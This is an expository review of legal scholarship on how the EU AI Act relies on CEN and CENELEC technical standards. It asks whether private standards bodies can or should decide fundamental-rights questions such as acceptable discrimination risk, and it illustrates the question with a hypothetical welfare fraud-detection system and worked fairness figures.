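# Legal scholars on leaving fundamental-rights judgments to the EU AI Act's technical standards

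## How the AI Act turns legal duties into technical standards

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places duties on a larger group that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Fundamental rights here are those in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter), such as privacy and non-discrimination. Most of the duties are brief and general. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical standards that will set out in detail how companies can meet them. Since 2021 legal scholars have objected that some of the questions these standards would have to settle, such as how much risk of discrimination a product may carry, are not technical.

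Suppose a software company sells welfare agencies a system that reads applications for sickness benefit and flags possible fraud for a case handler to investigate. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance gives almost exactly this product as an example of a high-risk AI system, because a flag can lead to scrutiny, or to the delay, suspension or refusal of money someone depends on. Annex III of the Act lists such uses, along with others in hiring, credit and policing. An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. Under the Act, the software company is the provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the agency is the deployer, which uses it in its own work.

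### From a legal duty to a cited standard

Legislators took the Act's design from product-safety law. Under the New Legislative Framework, the EU's model for goods from toys to lifts, the law sets out general duties, called essential requirements, that a product must meet before sale. Technical standards supply the detail. A maker that meets the requirements puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it anywhere in the Union. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that nobody had used this system to attest respect for fundamental rights before. The EU's general regulation on standards, from 2012, mentions health, safety and the environment but not rights.

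Articles 9 to 15 set out the essential requirements for high-risk AI systems, which cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The wording is loose. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but sets no limit on the share of honest claimants the fraud system may wrongly flag.

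To get from that wording to something an engineer can follow, the Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request. It sent one in May 2023 and replaced it two years later with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The ten topics stayed the same:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
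- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment

In its request, the Commission tells the drafters that all the standards must help to eliminate or minimise risks to Charter rights, but it gives neither discrimination nor fundamental rights a topic of its own. CEN and CENELEC must report on how they ensured conformity with EU law on fundamental rights. The Commission also asks for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, which are hard to set for a right, as discussed later.

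A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC called JTC 21, set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and counsellors, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the standards, they do not take part in the drafting. A draft then goes through a public enquiry and a vote before CEN and CENELEC publish it.

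Publication alone has no legal effect under the Act. The Commission must first assess whether the standard satisfies the requirements it is meant to cover. It hires consultants for this under some other laws but decided to assess AI Act standards itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex matching its clauses to provisions of the Act. By 21 October 2026, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline recorded only one citation, of a standard on quality management. The standard on risk management, which matters most for the dispute, was still in development. The delay in developing standards is one reason legislators in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses like the fraud system and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

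Once a standard is cited, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this moves the burden of proof onto public authorities, which can rebut the presumption by showing that the system does not conform. The presumption covers only the Act's requirements, so a claimant whom the fraud system singled out because of her nationality could still sue the agency under anti-discrimination law, whatever standard the provider had followed.

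Harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request to support EU laws, are voluntary. The provider of the fraud system may prove by other means that the system meets Articles 9 to 15. Gornet and Maxwell observe that this is harder and more expensive, and that manufacturers in other sectors seldom find it practical. For that reason, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius could argue as early as 2021 that the real rule-making would happen in standardisation.

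### Who checks the product

Before sale, a system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III do this themselves, without an independent inspector, even when the product affects people's subsistence. Those points cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare and credit, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice. The company behind the fraud system verifies its own quality management, examines its own technical documentation and checks that its development process matches that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. It follows these steps whether or not it has used a harmonised standard, but using one also gives it the presumption of conformity and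 a ready-made account of what "appropriate" and "acceptable" mean.

For biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces (point 1 of Annex III), standards also help determine who checks the system. A provider that has applied harmonised standards in full may check the system itself or go to a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state and usually private. If it has applied them only in part, or if neither standards nor the Commission's own substitute rules exist, it must use a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces rules for products on sale) takes the notified body's place.

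AI in regulated products is assessed under the procedure in the relevant product law. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets the manufacturer keep that option only if it has also applied standards, or the Commission's substitute rules, covering all the AI requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

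The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess the systems in points 2 to 8. It must first consider how well self-assessment protects fundamental rights and whether there are enough qualified assessors. Unless it adds this requirement, nobody outside the company has to examine the fraud system before an agency starts to use it.

### Article 9 and the acceptable risk

The risk management requirement brings the standard-writers closer to a decision about rights than any other requirement. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *Article 9*, in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the product as intended. It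 must also estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in that use and in foreseeable misuse, take account of what it learns from monitoring after sale, and adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

Paragraph 3 limits the exercise to risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce. If the fraud system flags too many people with irregular incomes, that is clearly the provider's concern. The provider is arguably not responsible for the risk that an understaffed agency leaves flagged claims in a queue for months, since no change to the software would fix that.

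Much of the later debate concerns the requirement in paragraph 5 that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the provider's measures, "is judged to be acceptable". This applies both to the risk from each hazard and to the overall risk of the system. The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Feasibility and acceptability are therefore separate tests, and a provider could do everything technically possible and still have a system that is too risky to sell.

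Much of the literature discusses earlier wording of the article. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) analyses the draft article. Gornet and Maxwell, who wrote shortly before the final text appeared, describe a duty to reduce residual risk to a "reasonable" level set by the state of the art. The adopted paragraph 5 does not use that word as its test, so an argument that depends on "reasonable" does not automatically apply to it, though the underlying difficulty may well remain.

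The adopted wording contains no scale of acceptability and does not specify who judges it. The provider runs the risk management system, so the provider makes the initial judgment. Paragraph 8 also requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and appropriate to the system's purpose, but it does not provide any.

Suppose tests find that the fraud system wrongly flags 2 in every 100 honest applicants born in the country and 4 in every 100 born abroad, and that each flag delays payment by three weeks. If 50,000 honest applicants born abroad apply in a year, 2,000 of them wait for their money, 1,000 more than at the lower rate. These figures give the provider a probability and at least a rough idea of severity, but Article 9 does not specify whether the 1,000 additional delays are acceptable. The committee drafting a standard can require providers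 to choose, justify and record a threshold, which leaves each provider to decide how much unequal treatment is tolerable, or it can make that decision itself by setting a maximum gap. Either way, someone has to make a value judgment about how much harm to tolerate, because the measurements do not settle that question.

### When the Commission may write the rules itself

Under *Article 41*, the European Commission may step in by adopting common specifications, which are its own technical rules and carry the same presumption of conformity as standards. It must consult an advisory forum and put the draft to a committee of member states.

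The Commission may write its own specifications if the relevant harmonised standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns", or if the standards bodies refused its request, missed the deadline or delivered something that does not comply with the request. In every case, the Official Journal must also contain no reference to harmonised standards covering the requirements in question, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period. The power is therefore mainly useful before the Commission cites a standard there. If the Commission finds a draft risk management standard too weak on discrimination, it can decline to cite the draft and write specifications instead. If it discovers the weakness after citing the standard, it would first have to withdraw the citation. Once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal its own specifications.

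### Why a right is not like a breaking force

A toy standard can state how much force a small part must withstand without coming off. A laboratory tests this by pulling on the part, and the result is the same in Lisbon and Helsinki. Setting the required force also involves a value judgment, since someone must decide how strong a pull to guard against. But people agree that choking is the harm, and the test does not depend on who buys the toy or why.

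Article 52 of the Charter, by contrast, allows limits on rights only if the law provides for them and they respect the essence of the right. They must also be necessary and proportionate, and must genuinely serve a recognised public aim or protect the rights of others. Courts and legislators apply this test to a particular measure. For example, when legislators used the 2026 amendments (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, they had to justify limiting free expression and the freedom to do business. They explained that the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, excludes consensual material and demands only reasonable safeguards from providers whose systems are not intended for such images. They concluded that it was prescribed by law, respected the essence of both freedoms and was proportionate.

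For the fraud system, the same test raises questions that the developer can hardly answer when selling it. Does national law allow the agency to profile claimants in this way? Would checking a random sample catch about as much fraud with less intrusion? How long does a flagged person go without money, and can she challenge the flag? The answers differ between agencies using identical software. Article 27 of the Act partly accounts for this by requiring a public agency to assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. But that duty falls on the deployer and is separate from the provider's conformity assessment and CE mark.

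Some rights cannot be balanced against other interests. Article 1 of the Charter declares human dignity inviolable, and Article 4 bans torture and degrading treatment without exception. It is hard to see what an acceptable residual risk to dignity would be, if "acceptable" means that enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh the harm.

Scholars have therefore argued over two questions. The first is whether legislators and courts may make these judgments, or a committee of experts working through private standards bodies. The second is whether anyone can put them into a standard at all, when so much depends on where and how a system is used. Answering one question does not settle the other. An elected parliament might be no better than JTC 21 at fixing in advance a discrimination threshold that suits every welfare agency in Europe. And even if engineers can measure a threshold, it might still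 be one that only a parliament should choose.

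## 2021–2022: the first objections, about who decides

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Later that year, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, described CEN and CENELEC as arguably the most important actors in the scheme, although the proposal mentioned neither. Their objection was mainly about who writes the rules that providers will follow in practice, and who can overrule them.

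### From voluntary standards to private rule-making

Providers could comply without following a standard, but that route was costlier and riskier, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that the option meant much in practice. Essential requirements are often too general for a company to apply directly, and under the 2021 draft even providers that chose their own route had to take relevant harmonised standards into account. The detailed rules would therefore come from CEN and CENELEC. Reading them would usually cost a few hundred euros per standard, because national standards bodies own the copyright.

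The Commission's answer that standards are voluntary rebuts any claim that the standards bodies can give orders to companies. But only the provider can choose whether to follow a standard. Someone claiming sickness benefits cannot choose which error rate the maker of the fraud-detection system tests against, so the voluntary status of standards does not protect her.

She would also struggle to influence the standard beforehand. Consumer organisations have long lacked the money to take part in standardisation. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the problem to be worse for AI, because the vast majority of affected communities have no experience of such work and may have no organisation at EU level. EU law tells the standards bodies to "encourage and facilitate" participation by consumer and social groups, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that existing efforts would produce much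 real engagement. Evidence on who sits in the AI committees came only later.

The claimant could not count on her elected representatives either, because the European Parliament has no binding veto over a harmonised standard. Parliament can object, as can any member state. Under the 2012 regulation on standards, as Schepel (2013) explains in *The New Approach to the New Approach*, the objection goes to a committee of member-state representatives. The committee's opinion is only advisory before the Commission cites the standard, but it binds the Commission afterwards. Governments acting together can therefore get a cited standard withdrawn, while Parliament can only start the procedure. Objections were rare under the older rules. The Commission counted seven in 2009 and 2010, and four of them led it to restrict or withdraw the presumption of conformity.

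Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that ordinary safety standards already contain value judgments. They argued that the Act's broad fundamental-rights aims would make such judgments much harder to pass off as engineering, and might plant "a constitutional bomb" under the New Legislative Framework.

### Four choices in the draft requirements

People often asked Veale for examples of these judgments. He later gave some, article by article, in *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, a note on the Commission's proposal.

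Article 9 requires providers to identify risks, but the proposal did not settle whether these are risks to individuals, groups or whole communities, and someone has to decide which groups count. If the fraud system makes a modest number of mistakes overall but many of them fall on one neighbourhood, the provider will notice only if it counts mistakes by neighbourhood. Veale also asked which harms should be included. Losing a payment is an obvious one, but research also describes harms of representation, where a system stereotypes people without necessarily changing any decision about them.

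Under Article 10, providers must examine their data for possible biases. A standard could limit this to the legal definitions of discrimination, or extend it to combinations of characteristics, such as older women born abroad. Parliament's amendments of June 2023 narrowed the examination to biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, according to de Vries, Kanevskaia and de Jager (2023), in *Internal Market 3.0*. The amendments did not specify which groups to compare. Veale warned against treating bias as the core of the problem, because it is only the most visible part. Developers who train a system on past fraud cases, for instance, are training it only on the fraud that somebody detected.

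Article 14, on human oversight, raises the question of how unsure a system must be before it warns its user. Veale asked whether a confidence level of 80% is enough for a red warning. If the fraud system's stated confidence is accurate, 10,000 flags at that level will include 2,000 mistakes. Whether the case handler should see a warning depends on how one weighs delayed payments to honest people against missed fraud. A committee makes that judgment itself if it sets the confidence level for warnings. Veale thought that if the committee left the level to providers, it would hardly have produced a standard.

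The last example is Article 15's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy. If the system judges 97% of 95,000 native-born applicants correctly but only 80% of 5,000 applicants born abroad, its overall accuracy is still about 96%. Only some measures penalise poor results for a subgroup, so the choice of measure affects whether the product passes. The draft also left open whether laboratory tests were enough or the system needed a trial in real conditions.

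### May the EU hand such choices to a private body?

EU law has limited the transfer of power to outside bodies since the Meroni judgments of 1958. Patrin (2021) reconstructs their history in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law agencies in Brussels run a compulsory system of payments on scrap iron. Two Italian steel companies contested their bills, and the Court annulled the High Authority's decisions against them. The Court objected that the agencies, unlike the High Authority, did not have to give reasons or publish data. It also held more generally that an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" that courts can strictly review, but not a wide discretion, because this "brings about an actual transfer of responsibility".

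Choosing a laboratory method looks like the first kind of power, but deciding how many honest claimants it is acceptable to keep waiting for their money looks much more like the second.

The Court has since applied the doctrine with some flexibility. In a 2014 case on short selling, it upheld powers that legislators had given the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's financial markets agency, because the law set conditions for their use and courts could review the results. But the agency is a public body, so the case is only a rough guide to what a private body may do.

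For decades, lawyers protected the standards system from Meroni by treating standards as outside the law. According to Schepel, they insisted that standards were private and voluntary and that the Commission did not endorse their content. On that view, the Commission had delegated nothing and courts had nothing to review. Two judgments made this position harder to defend.

The first case, in 2012, concerned Fra.bo, an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings. A private German association, the DVGW, set standards for the water industry and certified products against them. It began requiring fittings to withstand 3,000 hours in boiling water, and cancelled Fra.bo's certificate when the company could not produce satisfactory test results. German law presumed that certified fittings were compliant but also allowed other proof of compliance. The Court found this alternative "of little or no practical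 use", and noted that almost all German customers bought certified fittings. It concluded that the association "in reality holds the power to regulate the entry into the German market", and that the EU's rules on the free movement of goods therefore applied to it.

The AI Act is clearly similar, since a company may legally avoid the standard but often can't in practice. The judgment, however, concerned only a national body and a seller's access to a market, and Schepel reads it narrowly, as a ruling on German legislation that steered companies towards certification. The European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) asked whether the outcome would have been different if the alternative route had been easier. If so, the strength of the argument against AI standards depends on how hard it proves to comply with the Act without them.

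The second judgment was the Court of Justice of the European Union's *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). A builder had laid crushed stone under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin, the floors and ceilings cracked, and the repairs cost €1.5 million. The stone contained pyrite and did not meet the sulphur limits in the Irish version of a CEN standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret that standard, and the judges answered that it could. They held that a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited "forms part of EU law", because it determines whether a product has the presumption of conformity. They added that a standard has legal effects even though compliance can be proved in other ways. A private body had drafted this standard, but the Commission had "initiated, managed and monitored" the work.

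Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017) wrote in *The EP’s ‘European Standards’ Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* that the case caused "a serious crisis of faith" in the old belief that standards were not law. In July 2017, the European Parliament called for more control and accountability.

Critics can use these cases to argue that either the Commission really controls the standards, which makes them public acts whose content it must defend in court, or private bodies are exercising wide discretion with public effects, which Meroni forbids. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius raise a slightly different concern, that the New Legislative Framework relies on standards bodies being free from judicial scrutiny and the Court seemed to be taking that freedom away.

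The first half of the dilemma, having to defend a standard in court, involves nothing unlawful, but it could be a heavy burden. Schepel feared that lawsuits from every manufacturer with a grievance would paralyse the system, because CEN lacks the lawyers and the Commission lacks the technical staff to fight them.

For the second half, critics must also show that asking CEN for a standard is a delegation of power and that the discretion is too wide. Volpato (2017), in *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, compares the judgment in *James Elliott* with the earlier opinion of the Advocate General, who advises the Court. The Advocate General had called the arrangement a "controlled" delegation and wanted to treat standards as acts of the EU institutions. The Court avoided both descriptions and treated the standard as a private body's measure that implements EU law, a middle position the dilemma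 leaves out. It also described the drafting as "strictly governed by the essential requirements", which Volpato takes as a hint that the judges may think the discretion narrow enough. Judicial scrutiny, the development that worried Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, could also make the system easier to justify, because in the short-selling case the possibility of review counted in favour of the delegation.

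But this defence works better for crushed stone than for AI. For crushed stone, the Commission had listed the characteristics to be covered for each product family and had asked CEN for "a technical answer". For AI, words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" give the drafters much less guidance. The constitutional argument therefore does not show that the AI Act's use of standards is unlawful, but it does suggest that a standard setting how large a gap in wrongful fraud flags is tolerable would be harder to defend than one specifying how providers should record their tests.

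When Volpato wrote in 2017, the Court had not decided whether harmonised standards involve a delegation under Meroni, or whether it could invalidate one. The validity question was still open when scholars began writing about the AI proposal. The 2024 Public.Resource.Org judgment concerned public access to standards, and there was no cited AI Act standard to challenge until 2026.

### Ebers on governments, interest groups and courts

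Martin Ebers, who teaches IT law at the University of Tartu, shared much of this criticism but focused more on how standards bind governments. He made the case in an article (Ebers, in *Standardizing Artificial Intelligence*) and in a handbook chapter, *Standardizing AI* (2022). Companies may ignore a harmonised standard, but member states must accept every high-risk AI system that conforms to it. A state that added its own requirements could face an infringement action. In 2014 the Court ruled against Germany in such a case, for demanding more of construction products than the harmonised standards did. If a cited AI standard allowed a two-point gap in wrongful flags between groups, a national parliament that preferred one point probably could not make that a condition of sale. The state could still enforce its anti-discrimination law against the welfare agency. Even so, the obligation on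 member states is the best answer to the claim that standards are optional.

Ebers also examined the standards bodies' rules, under which interest groups can see documents, propose text and comment, but cannot vote. They lose even this limited role when CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard from the international bodies ISO or IEC. Taking part is also expensive because committees are spread across Europe, participation carries fees, and standards may take years to finish. The Commission conceded part of the problem in 2022, when it wrote of "uneven voting power to certain corporate interests" and proposed to reserve the main decisions for national standards bodies. The proposal did not give civil society a vote. As de Vries and colleagues note, CEN and CENELEC already consist of national bodies, so the change mattered more for ETSI, the third European standards organisation, which also admits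 companies.

The Commission can reply that it requests each standard and checks the result before citing it. Its draft request for the AI standards also asked CEN and CENELEC to bring in expertise on fundamental rights. Ebers was sceptical about the checks and quoted the Commission's own 2016 guide to product rules, according to which EU legislation provides no procedure for public authorities to "systematically verify or approve" the contents of standards. But Schepel had pointed out that under the 2012 regulation the Commission cites a standard if it "satisfies the requirements which it aims to cover", which the Commission can hardly know without assessing the standard. The Commission has since decided to assess the AI standards itself, so Ebers's evidence is now weaker.

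The reply answers the objection that no public authority looks at the standards. But it does not give Parliament a role, and experts on rights can improve a draft without giving the affected groups any power over it. Checking is also of limited use when the requirement is only that something be "appropriate".

Ebers did not expect judges to fill the gap. A standard is a private organisation's product, so the only EU act to challenge would be the Commission's decision to cite it. A court could review that decision for errors, but Ebers thought its review would be largely formal because the Commission's own check was. Schepel was more confident that such a case could get to court, at least for a manufacturer whose product a standard shuts out. Both may be right, because judges can hear a case and still leave the threshold unchanged. The route also seems to favour companies. A private party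 must show that the citation concerns it directly, which looks difficult for someone who thinks the standard too lax and is harmed only indirectly, through a provider and then an agency.

Ebers proposed that Parliament and the member states settle the basic ethical and legal questions in legislation, after a public debate, and that harmonised standards then specify the resulting duties for particular applications. Because even these standards can affect society widely, he suggested giving civil society groups votes, rights of appeal, places in technical bodies and free access to standards for non-commercial use. *The role of standards and standardisation processes in the EU’s Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the digital rights network EDRi with consumer and disability organisations, was stricter. It called fundamental rights "clearly beyond the expertise and remit" of the standards bodies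 and argued for limiting those bodies to matters such as technical performance, documentation and procedure.

The usual reply is that legislators lack the technical knowledge, and the European Community's experience supports this. Before 1985 it tried to write product rules into its directives. Schepel mentions one on roll-over protection for narrow tractors that ran to 43 pages, and another on lawnmower noise that took six years to get from proposal to adoption. De Vries and colleagues add that private standards draw on industry's up-to-date knowledge, and that loosely worded laws leave courts room to interpret them in the light of the Charter. This is a good argument against putting everything in the Act, but Ebers had not asked for that. Under his scheme, engineers would still write the technical detail.

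De Vries and colleagues also considered letting the Commission define the rights-related requirements through common specifications. A public institution would then make the decision, which would largely remove the objection to private rule-making. But they worried about how much discretion the 2021 draft gave the Commission, and Parliament would still not be making the decision.

Ebers's division is hardest to apply where the basic choice is a number. For the fraud system, legislators could decide that people born abroad must not face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged without a strong justification, and leave sample sizes and test methods to a committee. But no single limit on the difference in risk is likely to suit every agency, so somebody else would have to choose the figure unless legislators banned any difference, which may be impossible to achieve.

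## 2022–2024: whether a risk to a right can be measured and called acceptable

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, proposed in March 2024 that the European Commission choose such figures. Pouget and Zuhdi approached the problem from an engineering perspective. Zuhdi is a consultant on medical software, and the article compares the AI Act with sectors that already have detailed safety standards. Earlier critics had mostly asked who should decide, whereas Pouget and Zuhdi asked what a standard on risks to rights would have to contain. They found no existing standard that could serve as a model.

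### The risk matrix

In sectors such as medical devices, a manufacturer lists the ways its product could hurt someone and grades each one for severity and likelihood. In Pouget and Zuhdi's example, each scale has three levels. Severity ranges from temporary discomfort, to minor injury that needs treatment, to serious injury, permanent impairment or death. Likelihood ranges from rare to frequent. The two grades place the risk in a cell of a grid called a risk matrix, and the manufacturer's policy on acceptable risk determines which cells are tolerable and which require more work. If risk remains after that work, the manufacturer must show that its protective measures match the state of the art and that the benefits outweigh the risk. Medical device manufacturers can rely on clinical literature, long-established practice and measurable outcomes.

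The welfare fraud system is hard to place on such a grid, mainly because severity depends on the person affected. A three-week delay in payment is a nuisance to someone with savings and may mean eviction for someone without. The same flag may also affect several rights, such as data protection and non-discrimination, and there is no agreed scale for comparing an intrusion into privacy with unequal treatment. Pouget and Zuhdi count fifty rights in the Charter and point out that courts usually settle the trade-offs, with answers that tend to vary between national legal systems. The general standards on risk management, including one written for AI by the international bodies ISO and IEC, tell organisations to set criteria for acceptable risk but give no meaningful guidance on how.

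Critics in 2021 had feared that private committees would decide which risks to rights were acceptable, but by 2024 the committees at CEN and CENELEC were trying to avoid these decisions. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, they were reluctant to set thresholds for such risks because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to interpret legislation. Consumer and digital rights groups agreed that the committees should not set them.

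Pouget and Zuhdi therefore suggested that the Commission could issue guidelines or adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. It could define levels of severity for infringements of different rights, combine them with likelihood, and work with civil society on thresholds for particular uses. For systems that evaluate jobs, for example, it might decide that a consistent 20 percent disparity in scores between protected groups requires further investigation. The threshold for access to medical services might be much lower. The Commission has written rules this detailed before. Its specification for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV sets out how many experiments to run, who should administer the test, what to measure and what result is good enough.

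### Applying a 20 percent limit

Nobody can apply a limit of 20 percent without first deciding what to compare. The fraud system can illustrate this, although it is not Carnegie's example. Suppose the system checks 1,000 claimants in each of two groups, and investigators later establish who committed fraud.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants | 200 | 100 |
| Honest claimants | 800 | 900 |
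| Claimants flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged and fraudulent | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged but honest | 40 | 20 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 80% | 80% |
| Detection (share of fraudulent claimants flagged) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 5% | 2.2% |

The provider can truthfully say that the system passes one fairness measure, because a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the system catches the same share of fraud in each. But it fails another, because an honest claimant in Group A was more than twice as likely to come under suspicion as one in Group B.

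Better engineering would not necessarily remove the conflict. The three rates are tied together:

share of honest claimants flagged = (fraudulent ÷ honest claimants) × detection × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For Group A this gives 200/800 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 5%, and for Group B 100/900 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 2.2%. When precision and detection are equal, honest people in the group where fraud is more common are more likely to be wrongly flagged, unless the system flags no honest people. The provider could cut Group A's rate to 2.2% while still catching 160 fraudulent claimants, but precision there would rise to about 90%, so a flag would be more reliable in Group A than in Group B. It could instead raise Group B's rate to 5%, but this would benefit nobody and would wrongly flag 25 more honest people.

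Whether the system breaches the 20 percent limit depends on whether the difference is measured in relative terms or in percentage points. Group A's rate is 125% higher than Group B's, far over the limit, but the gap is only 2.8 percentage points, far under it. A limit of 20 percentage points would hardly protect anyone, because with Group B's rate at 2.2%, the system could wrongly flag up to 22% of honest people in Group A.

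Pouget and Zuhdi's proposal could still work if the Commission specified the measure along with the number, as it did for medical tests. But a public institution cannot just pick a percentage and leave the rest to engineers, because in this example the choice between relative and absolute gaps matters more than whether the limit is 10 or 20 percent.

### Gornet and Maxwell: measures but no thresholds

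Gornet and Maxwell went further and argued that technical standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights at all. They say that whether someone's rights have been violated depends too much on context and needs a judge to decide. They give a real example similar to the fraud case, a dispute over COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. Journalists accused it of penalising African Americans according to one measure of fairness, while it satisfied another. A committee that wrote one such measure into a standard would be making the kind of choice that lawmakers and judges normally make.

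Their facial-recognition example concerns how to summarise error rates across groups, for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has described several methods. One compares the groups with the most and fewest errors, but a slight change in the parameters can completely change the result. Another uses the average of all the groups, which is more stable but, like an overall accuracy figure, can hide poor performance for one group. The type of error also matters, because a false match in police use can lead to a wrongful accusation, while a false non-match at the door of a building shuts out someone entitled to enter.

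Gornet and Maxwell would still have standards define a common vocabulary, list the known fairness measures, and explain how to run a risk management system or an impact assessment. Standards could also describe how a company should organise responsibility for these matters. But in their view a standard should not prescribe which definition of fairness suits a particular use, how much unfairness is tolerable, how to trade fairness against performance, or which risks are acceptable. They argue that a fairness threshold would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, and that providers could use it to call a system fair enough and stop improving it.

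That objection is strong against a threshold used as a pass mark but weaker against Pouget and Zuhdi's version, where a 20 percent disparity only triggers an investigation. A gap in results is a warning sign and does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, because it may be justified. However, a trigger can easily become a pass mark. If the limit appeared in a cited standard, a provider with a gap of 19 percent would have the presumption of conformity and little reason to look further.

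Gornet and Maxwell also warn that consumers often take the CE mark for a guarantee of quality, although no public authority has necessarily approved the product. Some breast implants and glucose monitors that carried the mark were seriously defective. They infer from other products that people will probably read the mark on an AI system as a sign that the system respects fundamental rights. With the fraud system, the welfare agency buying it is probably the one at risk of being misled. A claimant may never see the mark, but the agency could take it as a reason not to ask about error rates.

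### How much precision does the judgment need?

Safety engineers do not have an exact scale of harm either. The example matrix puts a serious injury and a death on the same level, and "possible" covers a wide range of probabilities. Manufacturers use the matrix to rank risks roughly and decide which to deal with first. A rough ranking seems possible for rights too. Most people would agree that stopping an honest person's only income for three months is worse than asking her for one more document, and a provider can set priorities on that basis without putting a number on either harm.

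Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) point out in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that courts also judge risks without exact measurement. In the common law of negligence, judges consider how likely and how severe the harm is, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. Judges rarely weigh these factors with "algebraic precision", and mainly try to avoid an obvious mismatch between the risk and the effort spent on reducing it.

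Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued against the Commission's draft of Article 9, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The phrase came from EU law on medical devices, where the Commission had objected in 2010 to a standard that let manufacturers consider costs. After the standard changed, the bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute under the same title, Fraser (2023) compared technical standards to a pressure valve because a provider, unable to reduce a risk without end, would meet the standard and declare that it had done everything possible. Legislators later adopted Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" but not its proposal that a risk be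 "reasonably" judged acceptable.

Judging risk by reasonableness makes the trade-offs explicit, but people can still disagree about how to weigh them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conceded that a commercial provider has an interest in settling doubts in favour of lower costs. They wanted the law to give more weight to reducing risk than to saving money, and they wanted affected groups and regulators to help make or guide the judgments.

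They also welcomed Parliament's proposal to weigh risk measures against a system's benefits, but Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, objected to it. Mantelero argues that a developer can assess the harm its system may do to rights because human rights and binding safety rules define what to look for. Nothing similar defines the benefits, which may be purely economic. A company that weighs the two would therefore be deciding for itself what society gains and restricting other people's rights on that basis. This is a serious problem for any test of reasonableness that a provider applies alone, but less serious if a regulator has specified which benefits count.

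In 2026, Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposed interpreting the adopted Act using a rule from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino had also recommended. Under this rule, a provider must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction it achieves. Teichmann adds that systematic discrimination would probably never count as an acceptable residual risk, and that providers must do more as techniques improve. The proposal fits Article 9 only partly, because the article refers to technical feasibility, and a technically feasible measure can still cost far more than it is worth.

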